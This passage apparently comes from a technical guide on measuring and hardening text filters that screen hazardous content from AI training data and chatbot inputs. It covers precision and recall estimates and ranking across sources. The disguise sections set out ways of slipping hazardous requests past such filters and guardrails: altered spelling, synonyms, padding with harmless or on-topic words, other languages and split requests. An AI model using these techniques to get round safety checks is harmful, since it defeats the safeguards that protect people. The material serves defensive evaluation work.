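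The number of texts behind each score shows the effect. The paper does not report the counts of hits and misses below, but they follow from its percentages and test set sizes.

| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages | Added by the web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 9,782 | 10,809 | 1,027 |
| Caught (recall × on target) | 9,588 | 10,615 | 1,027 |
| Missed | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Harmless | 12,884 | 19,521 | 6,637 |
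| Wrongly flagged (caught ÷ precision − caught) | about 6,864 | about 13,500 | about 6,636 |

The web pages added 1,027 hits, no misses and, apart from a rounding error, one false alarm for every harmless page. The list was certain to flag these pages, so the hazardous ones raised recall and the harmless ones lowered precision. Neither change measures how well the list separates hazardous web pages from harmless ones, and its recall on web pages remains unknown. The same bias appears in a milder form whenever keywords help to choose the test texts, as they did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

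Llama labeled 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web pages as on target, which gives an estimated precision of 11.4% on the web. If these pages are typical of everything the list flagged and Llama's labels are right, about eight of every nine web pages the list removed were harmless.

The false positive rate also depends heavily on the source. On the papers and rewrites, the list flagged about 6,864 of 12,884 harmless texts, or 53%. Most of these were about general biology. The list flagged 34.5 million of the 410 million web pages in the main training collection. If 88.6% of the flagged pages were harmless, the false positive rate on the web was about 7.5%. Precision was still much lower on the web than on the papers, because so few web pages are on target.

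The 98.02% figure is better supported, but it covers a narrow range of texts. Three quarters of the 9,782 hazardous documents are papers rewritten by a language model, which probably kept most of the technical terms. If O'Brien and colleagues rewrote each paper once in each form, there were about 2,450 artificial transcripts. Even if all 194 misses were among these, the list would still have caught 92% of the artificial transcripts, though real ones could be harder to catch.

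Measuring recall on web pages requires checking a sample of the 375 million pages that the list did not flag. About 3.9 million of the flagged pages (11.4%) are on target, so for recall to be at least 98%, the list can have missed at most about 80,000, or one in every 4,700 unflagged pages. By the rule of three, showing this would take a random sample of about 14,000 unflagged pages with none on target. Showing that recall is at least 90% would take a sample of about 2,600, again with none on target.

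Both samples are much smaller than the 75,000 flagged pages that Llama labelled. About 1% of the pages in this collection are on target, whereas 0.1% of the texts in the million-text example were hazardous, so finding the same number of relevant pages takes fewer labels here. People would still have to check every apparent miss for labelling errors.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on the filtered data provide indirect evidence about recall. On a version of the WMDP-Bio exam that hid the answer options, the score fell from 36.3% without filtering to 24.4% with the blocklist, about the level of guessing. On a multiple-choice version without questions that a model could answer from the options alone, the score fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, still well above guessing. The filter clearly removed much of the text that helps with this exam, but these results are weaker evidence about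 hazardous text that the exam does not cover.

### Anthropic's comparison of data filters

Chen and colleagues' synthetic test documents were a language model's answers to exam questions. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without its usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. The synthetic documents therefore included none of the scanned patents, forum arguments and broken tables found on the web.

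On these documents, the large model with written rules scored an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small trained model. Chen and colleagues then compared three filters on real data: the small model alone, the small model followed by the large one, and the small model together with the list of hazardous names.

Chen and colleagues wanted a model trained on the filtered data to score lower on WMDP but not on ordinary science questions. By this measure, adding the large model made the filter worse. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve or worsen it. They suggest that the small model was already catching most documents with those names. They did not report a separate F1 score for the list because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

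The final filter used only the small model. It lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% (± 0.4 points) to 30.8% (± 0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on ordinary tasks did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues' explanations, the difference between real and synthetic documents and the limits of written rules, are both plausible. But the experiment compared the small model alone with the small and large models combined, so the large model might still have done well by itself. An F1 gap of 0.02 could also be due to chance unless the synthetic test set was large.

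The team also read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found that they matched the target. As with the flagged web pages in *Deep Ignorance*, this is evidence about precision but not recall.

### The Telegram classifier outside its home communities

Ricaldi and colleagues took their labelled messages from 11 Telegram communities that specialised in services such as criminal web hosting. They then ran their chosen classifier, logistic regression on TF-IDF values, on 1.1 million messages from 167 communities, many of them devoted to other kinds of crime. To check the results, a person labelled 50 flagged messages from the original communities and 100 from the others.

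Precision was 84% in the original communities (Wilson interval 71–92%) and 78% outside them (69–85%). With samples of this size, precision could have fallen by much more than 6 points or not at all.

The individual categories changed more than the total. Precision for web hosting fell from 72% (21 of 29 labels correct) to 41% (21 of 51). Precision for remote access to Windows computers rose from 32% to 57%, although the first figure is based on only 19 labels. The overall figure would have badly misled an owner who mainly wanted to find web hosting.

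The person also labelled 50 messages that the classifier had not flagged, and five advertised one of the services. Ricaldi and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of recall for the whole collection. If the 50 messages were typical, the classifier would have missed about 91,000 advertisements and caught roughly 170,000, for a recall of about 65%. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate alone, recall could be anywhere from 47% to 81%. On the original test set, recall by category was 91.7%.

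Ricaldi and colleagues did not run the keyword list on the messages from other communities, so we cannot tell from their study whether the learned weights were the right choice there.

### When the ranking carries over

The filter that does better on familiar texts often does better on unfamiliar ones too, so a developer choosing between two filters may not need to know their exact recall on unfamiliar texts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this relationship as so normal for language models that its analysis subtracts the effect before looking for other patterns.

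In some cases the relation is close to a straight line:

score on new texts = a + b × score on familiar texts

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes this pattern, known as accuracy-on-the-line, which researchers have found in many image-recognition tasks. To estimate a and b, a developer has to test several classifiers on both kinds of text. If all of them score between 98% and 99% on the familiar texts, the fit is of little use, because chance may account for most of the differences between their scores.

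Rathi and Radford ranked six versions of a classifier for medical words on a mixture of academic papers and web pages, then on web pages alone, and got nearly the same ranking. From worst to best, the F1 scores on the mixture were 0.794, 0.808, 0.830, 0.834, 0.844 and 0.856. On web pages, the same versions scored 0.812, 0.834, 0.880, 0.877, 0.885 and 0.894, so only the third and fourth changed places. Better classifiers also made more effective filters when the researchers trained new models on the filtered data. The web pages were a fairly easy test of transfer, since about a quarter of the classifiers' training documents were web pages.

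Verma's three word-based classifiers ranked in the same order by F1 on a random split, on articles from a different period and on unfamiliar topics. All three used the same words and differed only in how they fitted the weights. A fine-tuned language model beat the best of them on the random split but did worse than it on unfamiliar topics, where the language model's AUC was 0.965 and the word-based classifier's was 0.987.

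The reversal makes sense if the language model had learned the agency's house style more thoroughly. That would have raised its score in the random split and caused more errors on new topics. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) created this situation by planting shortcuts in three text datasets in three different ways. As long as the shortcut held, ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher than a method designed to ignore unstable features. When the researchers reversed the shortcut, ordinary training scored 6.9 to 58.1 points lower than that method in all nine cases. A shortcut in real text is more likely to disappear than to reverse, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

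A ranking of filters is most likely to hold on new sources when the filters use the same kind of evidence, the gap between them is larger than chance would produce, and the test contains no strong clue to which source a text came from. Two versions of a blocklist often use the same kind of evidence, but a blocklist and a filter with learned weights do not, because the weights can pick up a source's style and a list of technical terms mostly cannot.

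The choice of measure can also change which classifier ranks higher. *Baszta* compared logistic regression with a form of Naive Bayes on Polish texts. On familiar texts, logistic regression had the higher F1 whether the measure weighted categories or decisions equally. On outside texts, it still led when categories were weighted equally, 0.462 to 0.393, but trailed when decisions were, 0.642 to 0.690. On these results, an owner who cares most about a rare hazard would choose logistic regression, while one who cares most about the total number of errors would choose Naive Bayes.

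A developer can check the ranking of candidate filters with a leave-one-dataset-out test, running every candidate on each left-out source. If one filter ranks first on all of them, it is a reasonable choice for the next source too, though even the best candidate may be too weak to use. If the top filter changes from source to source, the developer should give most weight to the sources that resemble the texts the filter will process.

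## Testing on deliberately disguised text

A leave-one-dataset-out test measures how a filter handles unfamiliar writers who are not trying to get past it. The relevant measure for these writers is the share of their hazardous texts that the filter misses. When someone is trying to get past the filter, the developer needs to know whether any wording can do so and still be usable, and how hard that wording is to find.

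Suppose someone sends a running service k different wordings of the same request. If the filter has recall r and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − rᵏ

If a filter has 98% recall and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one disguised version gets through is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 51% for 35. Real attempts are not independent. The chance is lower if every version contains the same listed terms, because the filter will probably catch them all, and higher if the person learns from each refusal.

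*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err. The change need not be small or hard to notice. The paper gives the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. Viewers can see the cropping but put up with it, just as someone who wants beekeeping instructions will put up with odd spelling. The paper connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hand-written rules and human reviewers have the same weakness.

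A test also needs to specify the opponent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a keyword filter, the main questions are whether the opponent has the term list and sees each verdict, and how many attempts they get. Someone with the list can avoid every term on the first attempt, while someone who sees only refusals has to guess. Disguise tests matter most for filters on live services, because most people who write web pages have no reason to disguise anything and never learn whether a training-data filter removed their page.

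### Types of disguise

Most disguises belong to one of five general types, and an opponent can combine them:

- Altered spelling changes the characters of a listed term but leaves it readable to a person.
- Substituted terms replace listed words with synonyms, code words or descriptions.
- Added harmless text surrounds the hazardous part with ordinary writing on other subjects.
- Another language takes all or part of the text outside the filter's vocabulary.
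- A request split into parts spreads its terms over several messages, so that no single message contains enough of them.

Adding harmless text leaves the listed terms in place but changes the rest of the calculation. The other four types of disguise reduce the number of terms the filter can match in any one message.

### The arithmetic of evasion

If a writer describes the queen cell in other words, the sentence "Light the smoker, open the hive and cut out the queen cell" loses a term that adds 2.0 to its score. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5.

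Suppose the model has also learned a weight of −0.8 for each of the words "museum" and "antique". If the writer keeps the original sentence and adds both words, the score is 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.1 and the probability is 0.475. The filter passes this text too, although it still contains the whole instruction.

The table compares this model with two other filters that use the same three terms. One, a blocklist, flags a text with two or more matches. The other, a density score, flags a text when matches make up at least 20% of its length. The original sentence has 12 words.

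| Filter | Original | "Queen cell" replaced by two other words | Harmless words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.82, flagged | 0.38, passed | 0.475 after two words, passed |
| Blocklist | 3 matches, flagged | 2 matches, flagged | 3 matches, flagged |
| Density score | 25%, flagged | 17%, passed | 12.5% after 12 words, passed |

The blocklist still flags the sentence after one term is replaced only because the sentence had one more match than it needed. If the writer replaced a second term, the blocklist would pass the text. Adding words can never get a text past a pure blocklist, because every unlisted word has a weight of 0. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives learned classifiers the same property by ruling out negative weights. Replacing listed terms and adding unlisted words both lower a density score, so either can get a text past a filter that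 uses one.

The developer can use this arithmetic before collecting any disguised texts. For each hazardous test text that the filter catches, a short program can find the smallest number of different terms whose removal would let the text through. Counting different terms is safer than counting mentions. A manual that mentions each of the three terms ten times scores −3 + 45 = 42, but a writer can lower the score to −3 by consistently using other names for all three. If most of the caught texts depend on one or two terms, the filter's recall on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how well it will catch disguised ones.

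Spammers exploited negative weights long before anyone built hazard filters for language models. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an early test on Naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression) filters. Adding a fairly small number of easily identified harmless words let about half of the previously blocked spam through.

### Altered phishing emails

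Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared logistic regression on TF-IDF values with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further as a classifier. The emails for training and the ordinary test came from six public collections totalling 82,255 messages. The disguise test used 275 emails that other researchers had altered with four automatic tools, some of which change words and some of which change characters.

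| | TF-IDF with logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test emails | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy on altered emails | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| Altered phishing emails missed | 21 of 163 | 15 of 163 |
| Altered harmless emails flagged | 78 of 112 | 85 of 112 |

The word-based classifier made 99 mistakes on the altered emails, and 78 of them were harmless messages that it flagged as phishing. Its recall fell from 98.7% to 87.1%, while its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 69.6%. About an eighth of the disguised phishing got through, but a reader who saw only the drop in accuracy would put the share at a third.

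With 275 emails, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 64% runs from 58.2% to 69.4%. A program that flagged every email would have scored 59.3%, which is inside that interval. The test is also too small to rank the two classifiers. The two gave different answers on 49 emails, of which DistilBERT got 24 right and the word-based classifier got 25 right. At that level of disagreement, the test could reliably detect only a difference in accuracy of about 7 points or more.

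The study cannot separate the effect of the alterations from that of an unfamiliar source. The 275 emails came from a different collection than the training emails, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the classifiers on the unaltered originals. They did test them on 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails from the researchers who had produced the altered ones. The word-based classifier caught 85.0% of these and DistilBERT 89.0%, slightly less than the 87.1% and 90.8% of altered phishing emails they caught. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it offers no evidence that the alterations lowered recall. The study has no such comparison for harmless emails, and the unfamiliar source alone could account for the false alarms.

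Some of the labels may be wrong too. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), human judges tended to disagree that word changes made by automatic tools kept the original meaning. Those tools included two of the four used to produce the 275 emails. If a change turns a phishing email into nonsense, a classifier that passes it has not made an important mistake.

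Ahmed and Pourmoafi illustrate the burden of false alarms with an organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, 2% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 69.6%, the word-based classifier would flag about 34,000 of the 49,000 harmless messages. But colleagues do not disguise their emails to each other to evade filters. If the organisation's mail resembled the ordinary test emails, the classifier would flag about 770 harmless messages a day, whether or not attackers disguised their phishing emails.

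### Topic words added to unrelated questions

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested a filter for a chatbot that answers questions about Japanese export controls. The filter refuses questions on any other subject so that the operator does not have to pay for answering them. Because it admits questions on its topic, whereas a hazard filter blocks them, users can disguise an unrelated question by adding words about export controls. To get past a hazard filter, they would instead add harmless words to a hazardous question.

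The team trained the filters on 86 export-control questions and 86 others. Both methods use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a whole sentence. The first, a linear classifier, adds up these numbers using learned weights, much as a bag-of-words model does with word counts. The second, the centroid method, averages the embeddings of the 86 permitted questions and refuses any question whose embedding is too different from that average.

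For the disguise test, the team put one to five random terms from a list of 6,582 export-control terms in front of each of 336 unrelated questions. The table gives the share of these questions that each filter refused.

| Embedding model | Linear, 1 term | Linear, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.2% | 51.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| bge-m3 | 97.0% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
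| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98.2% | 68.5% | 55.1% | 8.9% |
| bert-base-japanese | 96.4% | 64.3% | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89.3% | 56.5% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

As expected, the linear classifier refused less often as terms were added, whichever embedding model it used, because each added term moved the embedding a little further towards the permitted side. With the first model in the table, refusals fell from 98.2% to 90.5%, 81.9%, 65.5% and finally 51.5%.

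The centroid method held up with that model but did much worse than the linear classifier with three of the others. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that random terms make a question less focused and so move it away from the tight cluster of real export-control questions. This may be true of that model, but it can't be a general property of the method, since the added terms had the opposite effect with most of the other models. An operator who chose the centroid method because of its best result and then switched to a cheaper embedding model could have a filter that refuses 9% of disguised questions.

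The team did not report refusals with no added terms, so the effect of the first term is unknown. They also measured refusals only for unrelated questions, so the results do not show how many genuine export-control questions the best centroid filter would refuse.

The team also tested the filters, which they had trained only on Japanese, on English translations of 34 unrelated questions. The linear classifier refused either 33 or all 34, depending on the embedding model. This result does not apply to a keyword-based hazard filter, because a blocklist lets unfamiliar text through, whereas a filter that admits only one topic can refuse it.

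### Building pairs and checking their meaning

Developers should test each text both with and without the disguise. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it tested 12 large language models rather than keyword filters. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 980 Chinese texts from collections of abusive and harmless posts and altered the written form of some characters. Each model judged the original and altered versions under the same conditions, so differences between the two results cannot be due to the texts coming from different sources.

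Comparing the pairs also showed that the models changed their verdict on 24.3% of the texts they had originally classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because other verdicts changed from wrong to right. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points.

Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the team altered only the words that decide the label, by 2.1 when they altered only the surrounding words, and by 8.5 when they altered both. Altering unlisted words should not change a pure blocklist's output, so any change would point to a fault in how the program splits or cleans the text. In a model with learned weights, a large change would mean that the output depends heavily on words unrelated to the hazard.

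The next step is to check that the altered texts still fit their labels. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if it keeps the label of the original, and tests this by comparing how accurately people classify the two versions. Many alterations fail such a check. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people kept changing words in texts to make a classifier mislabel them, and succeeded about half the time. Other people then read the successful versions and gave only 58% of them their original label.

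Invalid texts can greatly distort the miss rate. Suppose a developer alters 100 hazardous beekeeping texts and the filter misses 50 of them. Reviewers find that 29 of the missed texts and 45 of the caught ones are still usable instructions, and therefore valid. The miss rate on valid texts is 29 ÷ 74, or 39%, instead of 50%. Reviewers have to read the caught texts as well as the missed ones, because removing invalid texts only from the misses would make the filter look better than it is.

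How the developer phrases the question to reviewers matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning changes. It recommends asking reviewers directly whether the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting only changes that average at least 4. For instructions, a stricter question would be whether a beginner could still follow them. For example, "Light the heater, open the hive" differs from the original instruction by one word, but following it would not calm the bees.

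For altered spelling, reviewers can try to read the text. Wang and colleagues showed two people 572 altered characters from the SinoGlyphBench texts without context, and the two readers identified the original character 99.1% of the time.

### Altering harmless texts too

The developer should apply the same alterations to harmless texts. Otherwise a filter that flags anything with odd spelling will seem very good at catching disguises. In the SinoGlyphBench test, the share of harmless or unclear texts that the models flagged rose by 4.7 percentage points after alteration. The paper warns against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are common. A hazard filter will also process texts with errors made by poor spellers, second-language writers and scanning software.

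The developer should report the false positive rate on altered harmless texts separately. This rate estimates how often the filter flags harmless texts that happen to look disguised, and the developer should not use it as an estimate for all harmless traffic.

### Reporting by type and effort

An average score over all disguises depends mostly on which ones the developer included. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, reported results separately for fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. They tested three kinds of alteration at three levels of effort. The table gives F1 for two of their five classifiers: a random forest, which combines many decision trees based on TF-IDF values, and mBERT, a multilingual language model.

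| Classifier and alteration | None | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, altered characters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Random forest, altered spacing and punctuation | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Random forest, mixed languages | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| mBERT, altered characters | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| mBERT, altered spacing and punctuation | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
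| mBERT, mixed languages | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The random forest and mBERT look about equally good on unaltered messages and at low effort, but the random forest does much worse at medium and high effort. That drop is far too large to be chance, although small differences in the table mean little because the test set had only about 71 fraudulent messages.

The two classifiers faced different alterations. Chiuseni and colleagues altered messages for the random forest without regard to how it worked. Alterations of this kind lowered the F1 of mBERT and a second language model by less than 3% of its original value. When they instead altered the words each model gave the most attention, F1 fell by up to 35%. Fixed sets of disguises therefore tend to overstate a filter's safety against an opponent who adapts to it.

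Results for one type of alteration do not transfer reliably from one study to another, so the developer has to measure the effect of each type on the filter in question. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, disguising and breaking up words had limited effects on spam filters, while adding and substituting words greatly reduced their accuracy. But altered characters did the most damage to Chiuseni and colleagues' random forest.

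Procedures that disguise text by altering characters can differ widely in how often they succeed. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) applied four such procedures to 438 phishing emails that a logistic regression classifier had caught (*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*). The classifier missed 8% of the altered emails under one procedure and 73%, 83% and 97% under the others. In the emails that got through, the mildest procedure had changed about 6% of the words and the most effective one about 30%. Another changed 58% of the words but succeeded less often than the most effective one, so the share of altered words is not enough to measure effort. The results should also include how many attempts each procedure made and what information about the filter was available to it.

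Splitting the results in this way requires many original texts. Fifty hazardous texts, five types of disguise and three levels of effort produce 750 altered texts, but each combination still has only 50. Even if the filter catches all 50, the upper limit on its miss rate for that combination is 5.8%. The 750 texts are also not independent, because they are versions of the same 50. Wang and colleagues accounted for this in their intervals for SinoGlyphBench by resampling whole families of versions instead of single texts.

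### Keeping a secret set and repeating the test

Disguised texts stop being a fair test once developers have added terms from them to the list, so someone outside the team should build a second set and report only the totals for each type of disguise. Ideally, this set includes a type that the developers have not worked on. If the filter improves on the disguises they know but not on that one, their changes have probably not made it better at handling new disguises.

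*Catch Me If You Can* describes a phishing classifier trained against several attacking models, so that it does not become specialised in resisting only one. Even so, the results show how hard it is to defend against opponents who adapt.

The test set should also be kept secret because a list of disguises that work against a particular filter would help anyone trying to get past it. If the texts describe a real hazard, they are dangerous in themselves. The developer can limit both risks by restricting access to the set and publishing miss rates without examples.

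The developer should repeat the test after every change to the term list, the weights, the threshold or the program that prepares the text. Fixing one weakness can create another. For example, if the beekeeping developer retrains the model on museum pages to reduce false alarms, the weight of "museum" may fall from −0.8 to −1.6. Adding that single word to the original sentence would then get it past the filter. Running the old and new versions of the filter on the same pairs will reveal the new weakness even if recall on ordinary texts stays at 98%.

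## Repairs and what each one buys

Repairs to a keyword filter range from adding a short program that cleans up each text before filtering, which takes the fewest resources, to replacing the filter with a language model, which takes the most. Each repair prevents some kinds of error, and several cause new ones.

### Text normalisation

Normalisation rewrites a text in a standard form before the filter searches it for listed terms. The program might replace look-alike letters from other alphabets and rejoin words that someone has split with spaces. An altered spelling of "smoker" then matches the list again.

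*Baszta* tested normalisation on 520 Polish prompts, nearly all of them requests for help with crime. The table gives the classifier's F1, averaged over five categories of harm.

| Alteration | F1 without normalisation | F1 with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | – |
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
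| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 |

The alterations lowered the average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalisation raised it to 0.473, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The classifier was a language model, which can often make some use of a misspelt word. A blocklist probably gains more from normalisation, because it cannot match a misspelt word at all.

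The test favours the repair because the same team wrote the alterations and the program that reverses them. The team warns that the result does not cover an attacker who adapts. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, since the 520 prompts include no safe ones.

Normalisation can cause false alarms by turning harmless words into listed ones. If the program deletes spaces and punctuation before the filter searches for strings of letters, "which I've" becomes "whichive", which contains "hive". If the program reduces double letters to single ones in both the text and the list, "brood" becomes "brod", so an essay on Kafka's friend Max Brod contains a listed term.

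A more selective program changes only strings that are not ordinary words, so it leaves "which I've" unchanged. To measure how many false positives normalisation still adds, the developer can run the filter on harmless texts with and without normalisation, then count the texts it flags only when they are normalised.

Even perfect normalisation only undoes altered spelling. A writer who calls the hive "the box the bees live in" has not misspelt anything.

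### Character sequences

A filter can also tolerate altered spelling by counting short sequences of characters, called character n-grams, instead of whole words. With sequences of three, "smoker" becomes "smo", "mok", "oke" and "ker". Changing the first letter leaves three of the four sequences intact, but changing the third letter leaves only "ker". Longer names keep more of their sequences. "Propolis" has six, and changing one letter removes at most three.

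False alarms come from ordinary words that share sequences with hazardous ones. Suppose the model divides the weight of 1.0 for "smoker" equally among its four sequences. "Poker" contains "oke" and "ker", so each mention adds 0.5. A page that mentions poker seven times scores −3 + 3.5 = 0.5, and the filter flags it.

Adding pages about card games to the harmless training texts would prevent the false alarms, but it would also move most of the weight to "smo" and "mok". Changing the second letter of "smoker" would then remove both sequences, so the classifier would lose much of its protection against altered spelling.

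Tsatsos found that character sequences separated contrast pairs slightly better than single words did, but the prompts in those pairs were not disguised. The word-count model in *Baszta* used both words and character sequences, so its scores don't show what the sequences added.

### Spreading the weight

The beekeeping model depends on three terms with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, which add up to 4.5. A model with nine terms weighted 0.5 each has the same total. Both models have a constant of −3, so a text that contains all of a model's terms scores 1.5. The filter flags scores above 0. The table shows what happens when a writer replaces terms, starting with the heaviest.

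| Terms replaced | Score with three terms | Score with nine terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

Getting a text past the second model takes three replaced terms, compared with one for the first. But the second model flags only texts with at least seven of its nine terms, so it would miss "Light the smoker, open the hive and cut out the queen cell", which has three. Raising the constant to −1 would let the model catch this sentence, but it would also flag every harmless page that contains any three of the terms. Spreading the weight therefore suits long documents better than short requests.

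The penalty on large weights in logistic regression already spreads weight across terms to some extent. The squared weights add up to 7.25 in the three-term model and 2.25 in the nine-term model, so fitting will favor the nine-term model if the nine terms usually occur together. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the classifier would still catch a text that lost a term.

### Training for missing words

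*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains classifiers to tolerate missing words. For each training text, the method assumes that an opponent will delete the K words that contribute most to the correct verdict, and it chooses the weights that work best after those deletions.

Their starting point was a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up word weights and tries to keep every training text at least 1 point on the correct side of the threshold. With deletions, the loss for one text is

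loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

Here y is 1 for a hazardous text and −1 for a harmless one, and s is the total contribution of the K deleted words. The method sums the losses and adds a penalty on large weights.

If nobody deletes anything, both beekeeping models have a loss of 0 on a text that contains all their terms, because the score of 1.5 is more than 1 point above the threshold. With K = 1, deleting "queen cell" raises the three-term model's loss to 1 − 1.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, while deleting a term worth 0.5 leaves the nine-term model's loss at 0. Training will therefore favour the nine-term model when the texts contain enough of its terms.

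Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two collections of about 5,000 emails each. They trained on 50 emails at a time and deleted words from the test emails. On a public collection, their method made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even with no words deleted. On one researcher's mail, represented by 185 terms, it did better until about 20 terms were missing. Beyond that, neither classifier did better than always choosing the more common label.

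These tests were easier than a real attack because they deleted words at random, while a real opponent would remove the most useful ones. The researchers also chose K using emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, but a filter's owner has to guess how many terms people will replace. Their fitting method was practical for only about a thousand texts and a thousand words, and the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist has 6,178 terms.

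The method also does not account for added words. It represents deleting a word by setting its count to zero, which is a good model of replacing "queen cell" with an unlisted description, but the loss does not cover a writer adding "museum" and "antique" to lower the score. Ruling out negative weights would prevent this in a filter that adds up plain word counts.

### Anticipating the opponent's response

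*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer loses something with each change to an email. The spammer looks for the changes that will get the email past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than success is worth. The filter's owner then works out what those emails will look like.

The original filter was Naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each email is if it is spam. The adjusted filter replaces that estimate with

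P(received email | spam) = sum of P(original email | spam)

The sum covers every original email that the spammer would turn into the one received. In the beekeeping example, the full instruction plus "museum" and "antique" scores −0.1, just below the threshold. Without either of the added words, it would score 0.7. Adding them would be an easy way to disguise the instruction, so the adjusted filter treats the text as more suspicious than its score suggests.

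Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table shows how many spam emails the filter missed when a false alarm counted as ten times as bad as a miss.

| Spammer's changes | Missed by ordinary Naive Bayes | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
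| Up to 20 words replaced with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjustment fully repaired the damage from added words. It worked less well against synonyms, probably because replacing a word removes evidence that adding a word leaves in place.

False alarms also fell, from two to one or none. The model was built on the assumption that spammers disguise their emails, so looking like ordinary spam counted as evidence that an email was innocent. This assumption is dangerous in a hazard filter, since most people who write hazardous texts have no reason to disguise them. An owner can also keep the original filter and flag any text that either filter flags, but this loses the reduction in false alarms.

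The adjusted filter also relied on accurate information about which changes the spammer could make, what they cost and how much success was worth, all of which real owners can only estimate. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the game never settled. Words the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked harmless again, and the cycle repeated.

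### More varied training data

Adding other kinds of writing to the training data can help with both unfamiliar sources and disguises. If a beekeeping filter was trained only on manuals, adding lecture transcripts may give it weights for phrases a lecturer is likely to use, such as "the box" and "lift this out".

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous papers as lectures, exams and articles. The rewrites added little to their blocklist because its terms came from the original papers. Rewrites are more useful for training a classifier, such as the small language model they used to recheck what the blocklist flagged.

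To test whether papers rewritten as lectures help a classifier recognise real lectures, a developer would train one classifier with the rewrites and one without, then compare them on transcripts of real lectures. The blocklist's score on the papers and rewrites doesn't show this. If the rewrites keep the papers' technical terms, a classifier trained on them would learn how lectures are laid out but still depend on those terms.

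*Baszta* reports a large gain from artificial data, but the gain could have come entirely from flagging more texts. Most of its training texts were statements, while the outside benchmark consisted of instructions. After the team added 340 artificial crime prompts written as instructions, F1 for crime on the benchmark rose from 0.675 to 0.985. A program that flagged every prompt would also score 0.985, because 505 of the 520 benchmark prompts were about crime.

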